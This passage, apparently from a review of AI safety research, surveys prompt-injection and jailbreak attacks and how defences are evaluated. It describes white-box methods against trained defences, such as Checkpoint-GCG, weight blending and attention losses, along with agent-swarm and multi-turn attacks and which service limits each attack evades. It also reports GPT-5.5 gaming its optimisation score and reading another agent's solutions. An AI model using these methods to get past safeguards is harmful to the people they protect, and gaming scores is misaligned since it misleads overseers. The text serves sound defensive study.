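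Some defences don't depend on the model recognising an attack. Nasr and colleagues left out defences in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text, because most of their attacks would certainly have failed. Such an agent can't handle tasks in which the next step depends on what it reads. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that spent hundreds of rounds trying to extract secrets from nine set-ups, and eventually broke every one that relied on the model to protect itself. The set-up that withstood the attacker used ordinary program code to check each reply before delivery, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Code can search a reply for a known secret much more easily than it can recognise a harmful answer, so this result is more encouraging for defending against injections than against jailbreaks.

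### People against the search

More than 500 people entered the contest, which had $20,000 in prizes. They wrote injections in a web page, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and revised their text. At least one person succeeded on each of 29 combinations of task, model and defence that the search had also attempted. The search succeeded on 69% of them, with up to 800 target calls each.

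This comparison favours the people, because many of them worked on each case independently while the search had a single run. Nasr and colleagues expect that several runs would have helped the search considerably. Only three people attempted all 29 cases. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two more cases than the search, and the other two people succeeded in fewer cases than the search. So the experiment is good evidence that the search missed working attacks, but weak evidence that a typical expert is better than the search.

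### Adaptive search on newer models

The newest models in that study date from 2025. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, tested models from late 2026 with a more elaborate text-only search. Sixteen AI agents worked in teams of two, wrote and tested injections, posted notes for one another and compared their best results. Together they could make up to 320 target calls for each of 100 test cases. Each cell below gives the share of cases in which they succeeded:

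| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 calls | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 calls | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 99% | 99% |

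The attack success rate against Gemini 4 Argon rose from zero to 34% when a stronger attacker model replaced the weaker one and the number of calls roughly doubled from 150. An adaptive test can therefore overstate a model's resistance, as a fixed test can, if the attacker is too weak.

Attackers can also learn from one case to the next. In most runs, the agents began with a fixed list of strategies that had worked on an older Gemini model. With this list, Gemini 4 Argon succeeded against Gemini 3.8 Flash in 66% of cases within 150 calls. When it started with an empty list and added a strategy after each new kind of success, it succeeded in 95%.

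In this study, Kurakin and colleagues gave the attacker harmless goals, such as making an agent that had just booked a tutoring session record someone's blood pressure. They did this to test whether a model follows instructions from the wrong source, separately from whether it recognises danger. Attacks with openly malicious goals might succeed less often. The researchers also switched off Google's separate protections, so the figures apply to the Gemini models, not to the products built on them.

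### Better white-box attacks on trained defences

Standard GCG did badly against SecAlign. Its loss at the end of the search on a model with SecAlign was higher than its loss at the start on a model with StruQ. *SecAlign* (2024) reports that the strongest injections succeeded at most 8% of the time, and suggests that models secure against prompt injection may therefore be possible. Later work supports a different explanation for the low success rate, which is that the search was getting stuck.

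In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) first checked whether the gradient helped GCG. On 50 cases, they compared GCG with a version that tested random swaps, giving both the same starting text, 500 steps and 512 candidates per step. Either version could do much better than the other in a single run, but the average difference was close to zero, and averaging over several starting texts shrank the gaps. These results agree with those of similar tests by Hofer and colleagues and by Nurlanov and colleagues.

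They then gave the search a different loss, based on attention. An attention head is a component that assigns a weight to each earlier token when the model computes the next one, and the weights add up to 1. The new loss is

L = Σ wₕ · (1 − aₕ)

where aₕ is the share of head h's attention that falls on the injected instruction, and wₕ measures how strongly that head affects the attacker's chosen output. Most heads have almost no effect, so their weights are set to zero. The loss reaches zero when every head that matters attends only to the injection. The attack minimises this loss first and then uses the result as the starting text for ordinary GCG.

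The new loss raised success against SecAlign from 32.5% to 57.5% on Llama-3-8B and from 57.5% to 77.5% on Mistral-7B, using 25 optimised tokens. More tokens helped even without the new loss. GCG's success on Llama-3-8B rose from 12.5% with the usual 20 tokens to 45% with 35. An attacker who controls a whole web page has no reason to stop at 20 tokens, so SecAlign's near-zero results depended partly on an arbitrary limit.

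Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, kept the loss and improved only the starting point. Their method, Checkpoint-GCG, uses checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. It first finds a suffix that works on the undefended model, then uses it as the starting text for an attack on an early checkpoint, where the defence is still weak. Each resulting suffix becomes the starting text for the next checkpoint, until the attacker has a suffix for the finished defence. The model changes only slightly between checkpoints, so a few swaps are often enough to repair the suffix.

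These are the results against SecAlign, on 50 cases per model:

| Model | GCG, 500 steps | GCG, as many steps as Checkpoint-GCG | Checkpoint-GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 6% | 12% | 88% |
| Mistral-7B | 18% | 22% | 96% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 32% | 32% | 84% |

The middle column shows that a longer search doesn't explain the improvement. The gap was even larger for universal suffixes. Checkpoint-GCG used ten prompts to make one suffix for Llama-3-8B, which worked on 75.3% of 198 other prompts. Standard GCG's suffix worked on none of them, even with the same number of steps.

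Normally only a developer, or an auditor working with one, has the checkpoints, and Yang and colleagues present Checkpoint-GCG mainly as a test to run before release. A developer can also train the model on the suffixes that the method finds. In a small trial, this cut the method's success rate on 20 new cases from 100% to 50%.

Attackers may not need the real checkpoints if both the original and the defended weights are public. Yang and colleagues made substitutes by blending the two:

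θ(t) = (1 − t) · θ_original + t · θ_defended

where θ stands for all the model's weights and t rises from 0 to 1. Attacking 51 of these blends in order succeeded in 18 of 20 cases on Llama-3-8B. The universal suffix also worked on 63.9% of prompts when they sent it unchanged to Meta-SecAlign-8B, a related model with a newer version of the defence. Suffixes made on Mistral and Qwen never worked there, which fits the general finding that attacks transfer best between close relatives. A customer of a closed service has neither set of weights and usually no close relative to practise on.

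### Letting AI agents design the attack

The agents in *Claudini* write optimisation algorithms instead of attack texts. Two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6, each wrote an algorithm that broke Meta-SecAlign-70B in every test. On the 8-billion-parameter version, Kimi's algorithm succeeded in 92% of cases and Claude's in 84%.

Besides the library of 33 published methods, the agents needed the weights of the models they practised on, graphics processors and a program that scored each attempt. The library mattered a great deal. On one practice task, Claude reduced the loss to 0.12 with the full library, but only to 2.12 when it started with just GCG, even though it found another published method online. The corresponding losses for GPT-5.5 were 1.06 and 6.03.

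The agents also needed supervision. GPT-5.5 noticed that the attack text could be longer than the target text the model had to print, so it started the search with the target text already included. This improved the score but not the optimiser, and the researchers told it to stop. In another run, GPT-5.5 looked up the solutions of a Claude agent working on the same machines and tried to build on them.

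*Claudini* proposes attacks designed by agents as the minimum test for any new defence. This seems reasonable when testers can obtain the defence's weights, because agents can rework an attack many times with little human effort. Text-only testing is still needed, since the attack algorithms search for strings of tokens and would rarely produce a persuasive excuse or a believable invoice.

### Whether gradients or optimisers are at fault

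In most of the cases that Yang and colleagues tested, Checkpoint-GCG found suffixes that broke SecAlign, on the same models and at the same length as those used with GCG. Where GCG had failed in these cases, it had therefore missed attacks that existed. The older optimisers likewise failed on puzzles that Carlini and colleagues had built to have solutions.

It is less clear how much gradients contributed. Yang and colleagues also used checkpoints with BEAST, which doesn't compute gradients, and its success rate against SecAlign on Llama-3-8B rose from zero to 80% in 20 cases. A good starting point therefore helps search with or without gradients. Pandya and colleagues used gradients with their attention loss but didn't report a version that used random swaps instead, so the improvement may come from the loss alone.

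*Claudini* provides the best evidence that gradients help. It compares the published methods on making five small models print random tokens, with equal computation for each. GCG's average loss was 4.4, compared with 12.3 for random search and 13.0 for RAILS, which had nearly matched GCG at jailbreaking Llama-2-7B. The change of task may explain why RAILS fell behind. A chat model readily writes an agreeable opening, so random swaps will sometimes make one more likely. A string of random tokens is so improbable that almost no random swap helps, and the search needs the gradient to find one that does.

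Claude's best algorithm reduced the average loss to 1.85. It builds on ADC, which begins with mixtures of tokens and gradually turns them into single ones. This lets the search follow the gradient in small steps, which GCG can't do. However, GCG did slightly better on Llama-2-7B.

These results suggest that gradients can be useful in attacks, although GCG gains little from them on ordinary attack targets and gets stuck easily. Better starting points, losses and algorithms can all make white-box attacks much stronger, so withstanding only standard GCG is weak evidence that a defence is robust.

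All of this evidence comes from open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and in most of the tests against trained defences the attacker only had to make the model print one word, which is easier than getting an agent to call a tool with the right arguments. Kurakin and colleagues cite Hofer and colleagues for the view that optimisation works less well on larger and newer models, but Hofer and colleagues used GCG and had no access to the weights of the closed models. Google could run Checkpoint-GCG or an agent-written optimiser on Gemini 4 Argon, which resisted the text-only search in 66% of cases. Without such a test, that figure doesn't show how well the model would resist an attacker who has its weights.

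## Evidence from deployed systems and human red teams

Most of the tests described so far attack a model on its own, but a commercial chatbot usually has more protection. Classifiers, smaller models that check requests and replies, can block an exchange, and the company's staff can look for patterns of misuse afterwards and close an account. Red teams, people whom a developer or public body invites to break a system, often face several of these protections at once, and they choose their own methods.

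Nearly all the evidence from deployed systems and human red teams concerns text-only attacks. Few people outside a company have the weights of its closed models, so the lack of reported gradient attacks on Claude or ChatGPT is not evidence that such attacks would fail.

### Prizes for a universal jailbreak

Anthropic trained its constitutional classifiers on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what Claude may and may not help with. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first generation cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Classifiers that let through 4.4% of attacks would be poor protection against an attacker who had thousands of attempts and needed only one answer. Anthropic worries more about universal jailbreaks, because a dangerous project usually takes many answers and a single approach that works for all of them saves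 the attacker from finding a new one each time.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a first contest in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was protected by a prototype of the classifiers. To win, they had to find one jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and nobody did.

A second contest took place in February 2025 on a demonstration version of the same model. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part and held more than 300,000 chats. Four teams passed all eight levels and earned $55,000 between them. One team used a universal jailbreak, another used one that HackerOne calls borderline-universal, and the other two needed several jailbreaks.

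One universal jailbreak in 300,000 chats is not comparable with an attack success rate (ASR), because most of those chats were steps in somebody's search, and whoever finds a universal jailbreak can reuse it with almost no effort until the developer blocks it. The two contests also can't show whether the classifiers got better or worse, since the system, the questions and the number of participants all changed.

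Anthropic now runs a permanent bounty, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, for reports of universal jailbreaks that get past the classifiers on its deployed systems.

### Hours of expert work

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, measures how long its experts take to break a system. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of malicious request, the newer model took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours in the time needed to find a universal jailbreak. The institute still found some way to bypass every system it tested.

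The factor of 40 is less precise than it looks, because the time to a first success depends heavily on luck. Suppose the experts search each model once, with a constant chance of success in every hour. Let T₁ and T₂ be the times they record and m₁ and m₂ the true averages. Then

P( (T₂/T₁) / (m₂/m₁) > r ) = 1 / (1 + r)

Setting r to 19 gives 5%, so the recorded ratio is more than 19 times too high in 5% of cases and more than 19 times too low in another 5%. On these assumptions, a recorded ratio of 40 is consistent with a true ratio from about 2 to 760. The newer model was very probably harder to break, but how much harder is quite uncertain.

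Protection also varies with the company and the request. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the institute's red team, reports that the latest models from some providers take about 30 minutes to break, while those from others take about five hours. Companies have concentrated on some dangerous requests, and the same team may need only about ten minutes for other requests. A model can therefore look very robust in its developer's report even while users are posting toxic replies from it.

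The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the red team had got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The article also describes an attack on an unnamed system in which the team's own algorithm sent thousands of prompts until the model gave a recipe for a lethal mixture. So "expert time" can include time spent waiting for a large automated trial-and-error search.

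In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once a team has such a tool, it can need fewer hours to find a jailbreak even if the safeguards haven't changed. It can also need more hours because a company has blocked its favourite methods, even if a newcomer with different ideas would break the safeguards quickly.

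### What Anthropic tests before a release

Anthropic releases its strongest model in two forms. Claude Fable, for general use, has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while Claude Mythos, for vetted organisations, has fewer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, describes five tests of the cybersecurity safeguards and related refusals:

| Tester | Effort | Result |
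|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 calls to the target | About as robust as Fable 5 |
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | No complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 automated and manual prompts | Nothing usable as a weapon |
| Gray Swan's trained attacker | 24 files of vulnerable code | No working exploit |
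| Gray Swan's trained attacker | 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions | Useful information on two dual-use questions |

(An exploit is a program that takes advantage of a security flaw. Dual-use questions are ones that both attackers and defenders might ask.)

All five attacks use only text. The card also describes analyses of the model's internals, but Anthropic uses those to judge how reliable its alignment assessment is, not to look for jailbreaks. Google's published search against Gemini 4 Argon, by Kurakin and colleagues, also used only text.

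Anthropic's automated attacker comes close to what a persistent customer could do. It is a language model without safety training that simulates a human red-teamer. It is told when a classifier has blocked it, and it can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Each task has a goal, such as encrypting a victim's files, and a program checks whether the attacker achieved it.

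Gray Swan's zero successes on 100 harmful questions are consistent with a true success rate of 1% or 2%. The usual 95% upper limit for no successes in 100 independent trials is about 3%.

The number of jailbreaks in Trajectory Labs' test depends on how success is defined. The testers reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic decided that one was permitted security work and that the other ten consisted of requests that its rules allowed individually. In four of those ten sessions, the testers still got a working exploit, with a second, weaker model supplying the critical steps. A judge who reads one reply at a time would count no jailbreaks, though the testers would count four sessions in which they reached their goal. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results on their own. If so, Fable 5.1 added little, but the card includes no experiment that tests this.

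The classifiers matter because the model doesn't refuse every malicious request on its own. Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, refused 90.3% of plainly malicious coding requests when tested without the extra safeguards. Roughly one in ten therefore succeeded with no attack. In the product, a classifier can intercept such a request and pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

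Gray Swan also tested prompt injection, with 1,804 attacks that people had written for its public competitions. It chose attacks that had transferred well between models and used them in 37 scenarios. The figures give the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
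| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

Models that had been targets in the competitions tend to do worse on this test because people tailored many of the attacks to them, so Anthropic left them out of the comparison. This is fairer, but it means the figures measure how well attacks written for other models transfer. A competition aimed at Fable 5.1 itself would be a harder test. Some of the resistance is also due to Opus 4.8, which answered in place of the newer models when a classifier intervened.

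These results already describe the previous version. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its replacement on 9 November.

### Persistent conversations

People who attack a chatbot rarely stop at one message. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, a report for the networking company Cisco dated 27 May, compared single prompts with conversations in which the attacker could adapt. They covered 15 closed models, with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 attacks in conversations. These are some of the results:

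| Model | ASR, single prompt | ASR, conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
| Nova Lite | 64% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |

Conley and Chang conclude that a low success rate for single prompts doesn't predict safety in a longer conversation. The table supports this, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the extra turns. An attacker who can send several messages can start with the single prompt, so the longer attack should succeed at least as often on the same requests with the same methods. But the success rate on Nova Lite was 35 percentage points lower in the multi-turn test. The two tests must differ in something besides length, probably the requests or the kinds of attack, and that difference could also explain some of the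 rise on GPT-5.4.

The margins of error are also probably too narrow, because the roughly 466 attacks on each model came from only about 97 conversations. For a measured rate of 25%, the usual formula gives a margin of about 4 percentage points with 466 independent attacks and about 9 with 97. If attacks in the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together, the true margin lies between the two. The gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 is far larger than this margin, but most differences among the safer models are not.

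Switching on reasoning halved the success rate of attacks on Grok in conversations under the same test. A company that builds a product on a model can therefore change the product's safety substantially with one setting. Conley and Chang tested models through their programming interfaces, without the filters and standing instructions of a finished product, so the figures aren't success rates against the Gemini or Claude apps.

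In a later test of the chatbots themselves, Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns (Constantin 2026, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, published on 27 July and based on reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*). The headline gives success rates of up to 88%, but that number matches the May result for Grok with reasoning off, averaged over many subjects, so it should not be read as the success rate for questions about biological weapons on the three chatbots. The July test is good evidence that a patient person could get past each company's safeguards at least once, but it doesn't establish how often that happens or how useful the information would be to an expert.

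### The dispute over Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and had judged the cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak that made Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Their report led the US government to put export controls on both models on 12 June. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

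Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the jailbreak was minor because every other model the company tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier and restored access on 1 July. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but that figure is for a fixed attack, not one that adapts to the defense. It also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

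Outsiders can't easily judge who was right. The security expert Moussouris says in Techzine's *Fix this code* that she is the only outside expert to have read the report behind the ban. A hacker publicly claimed a jailbreak soon after the launch, which led to a similar disagreement. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company denied it was a real jailbreak.

Anthropic has since proposed a scale for such disputes, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). It adds up scores for how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find. If the first score is zero, the total is zero, however many tasks the jailbreak works on. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a software flaw made public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have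 been serious then but would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

A scale like this helps a company decide which jailbreaks to fix first. It is a poor measure of how often safeguards fail, because a jailbreak's score can drop when other tools improve, even if the model hasn't changed. When Anthropic reports no critical jailbreak of Fable 5.1, it means that nobody has shown the company one that severe. The model could still have many lesser ones.

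### Why published cases mislead

Most public evidence about deployed systems starts with somebody's success. The expected number of published jailbreaks is roughly

J = N · p · d

where N is the number of attempts, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and d is the share of successes that people disclose. Suppose 100 times as many people attack Larch as Alder, and each attempt on Larch is half as likely to succeed. If attackers disclose the same share of successes on both, Larch will have 50 times as many published jailbreaks, although it is the safer model.

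The public evidence also depends on what people choose to disclose. A hobbyist may post a successful jailbreak at once, while a criminal has good reason to keep one secret. Developers choose which tests to commission and which figures to publish. Even a good contest can be hard to interpret, because a report of 300,000 chats doesn't separate serious attempts from idle ones.

Automated studies can count failed attempts as well as successful ones. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, ran four families of automated attack on Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, with 7,826 harmful requests and hundreds of thousands of attempts. All three models resisted most attempts. Five judge models rechecked every apparent success, which counted only if at least four agreed. This removes many false successes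 but can't recover a real one that the first check missed, so it is more likely to understate the attacks' success rate than to overstate it.

### How services limit each kind of attack

A provider can make most attacks harder, but each limit works against particular ones:

| Limit | Hinders most | Hardly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the weights secret | GCG on the target | PAIR, TAP, Best-of-N |
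| Withholding token probabilities | Random search guided by those probabilities | PAIR, TAP, Best-of-N |
| Restricting fine-tuning | Retraining the model to comply | All attacks through the prompt |
| Rate limits and account bans | Best-of-N and other long searches | GCG on a surrogate, a template that works at once |

The last row is the hardest to study, because official red teams don't face a stranger's risk of losing the account. Trajectory Labs sent nearly 90 requests an hour under contract to Anthropic. A customer who sent hostile requests at that rate might lose the account well before the 74th hour. Success rates from contracted testers therefore probably overstate what an attacker could do with one anonymous account, though a determined one can open several.

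Companies can also act after an attack has worked. Anthropic analyses past use for signs of misuse, and thezvi notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Fable customers must let the company keep their data for 30 days. An attacker may get one dangerous answer and lose access before getting the next. The risk of losing access matters most for projects that need many answers, and no benchmark in this field measures it.

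Stricter limits also block some legitimate users. Constantin reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. Anthropic tries to reduce this problem by giving vetted organisations access to Mythos, so that checking who is asking replaces some of the guessing about whether a request is legitimate.

None of these limits applies to a downloaded model. People weaken or remove the refusals in open models and post the altered copies, often labelled "uncensored", on public sites such as Hugging Face. Someone who runs such a copy doesn't need a jailbreak, and the original developer can't recall the copy. Jailbreak tests on open models still matter to companies that build products on the unaltered versions. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Conley and Chang found in November 2025 that open models were two to ten times as vulnerable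 to attacks in conversations as to attacks in single prompts.

### What outside evaluators can see

Outside testers could do more than a customer if developers let them. Anthropic has some evaluators test versions of a model with and without refusal training. For security reasons, however, it now requires external evaluations to run with its blocking classifiers on, as Gray Swan's prompt-injection test did. Such a test shows how the product behaves, but not how much of its resistance would remain if an attacker got past the classifiers.

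Two recent arrangements go further. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

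Access like an employee's does not have to include the weights, because the agreed scope can exclude them. Goodfire specialises in interpreting what happens inside models, so its work probably involves some access to the activations of OpenAI's models. But reading activations to understand a model is different from computing gradients to jailbreak it, and neither company has described its arrangement as white-box jailbreak testing.
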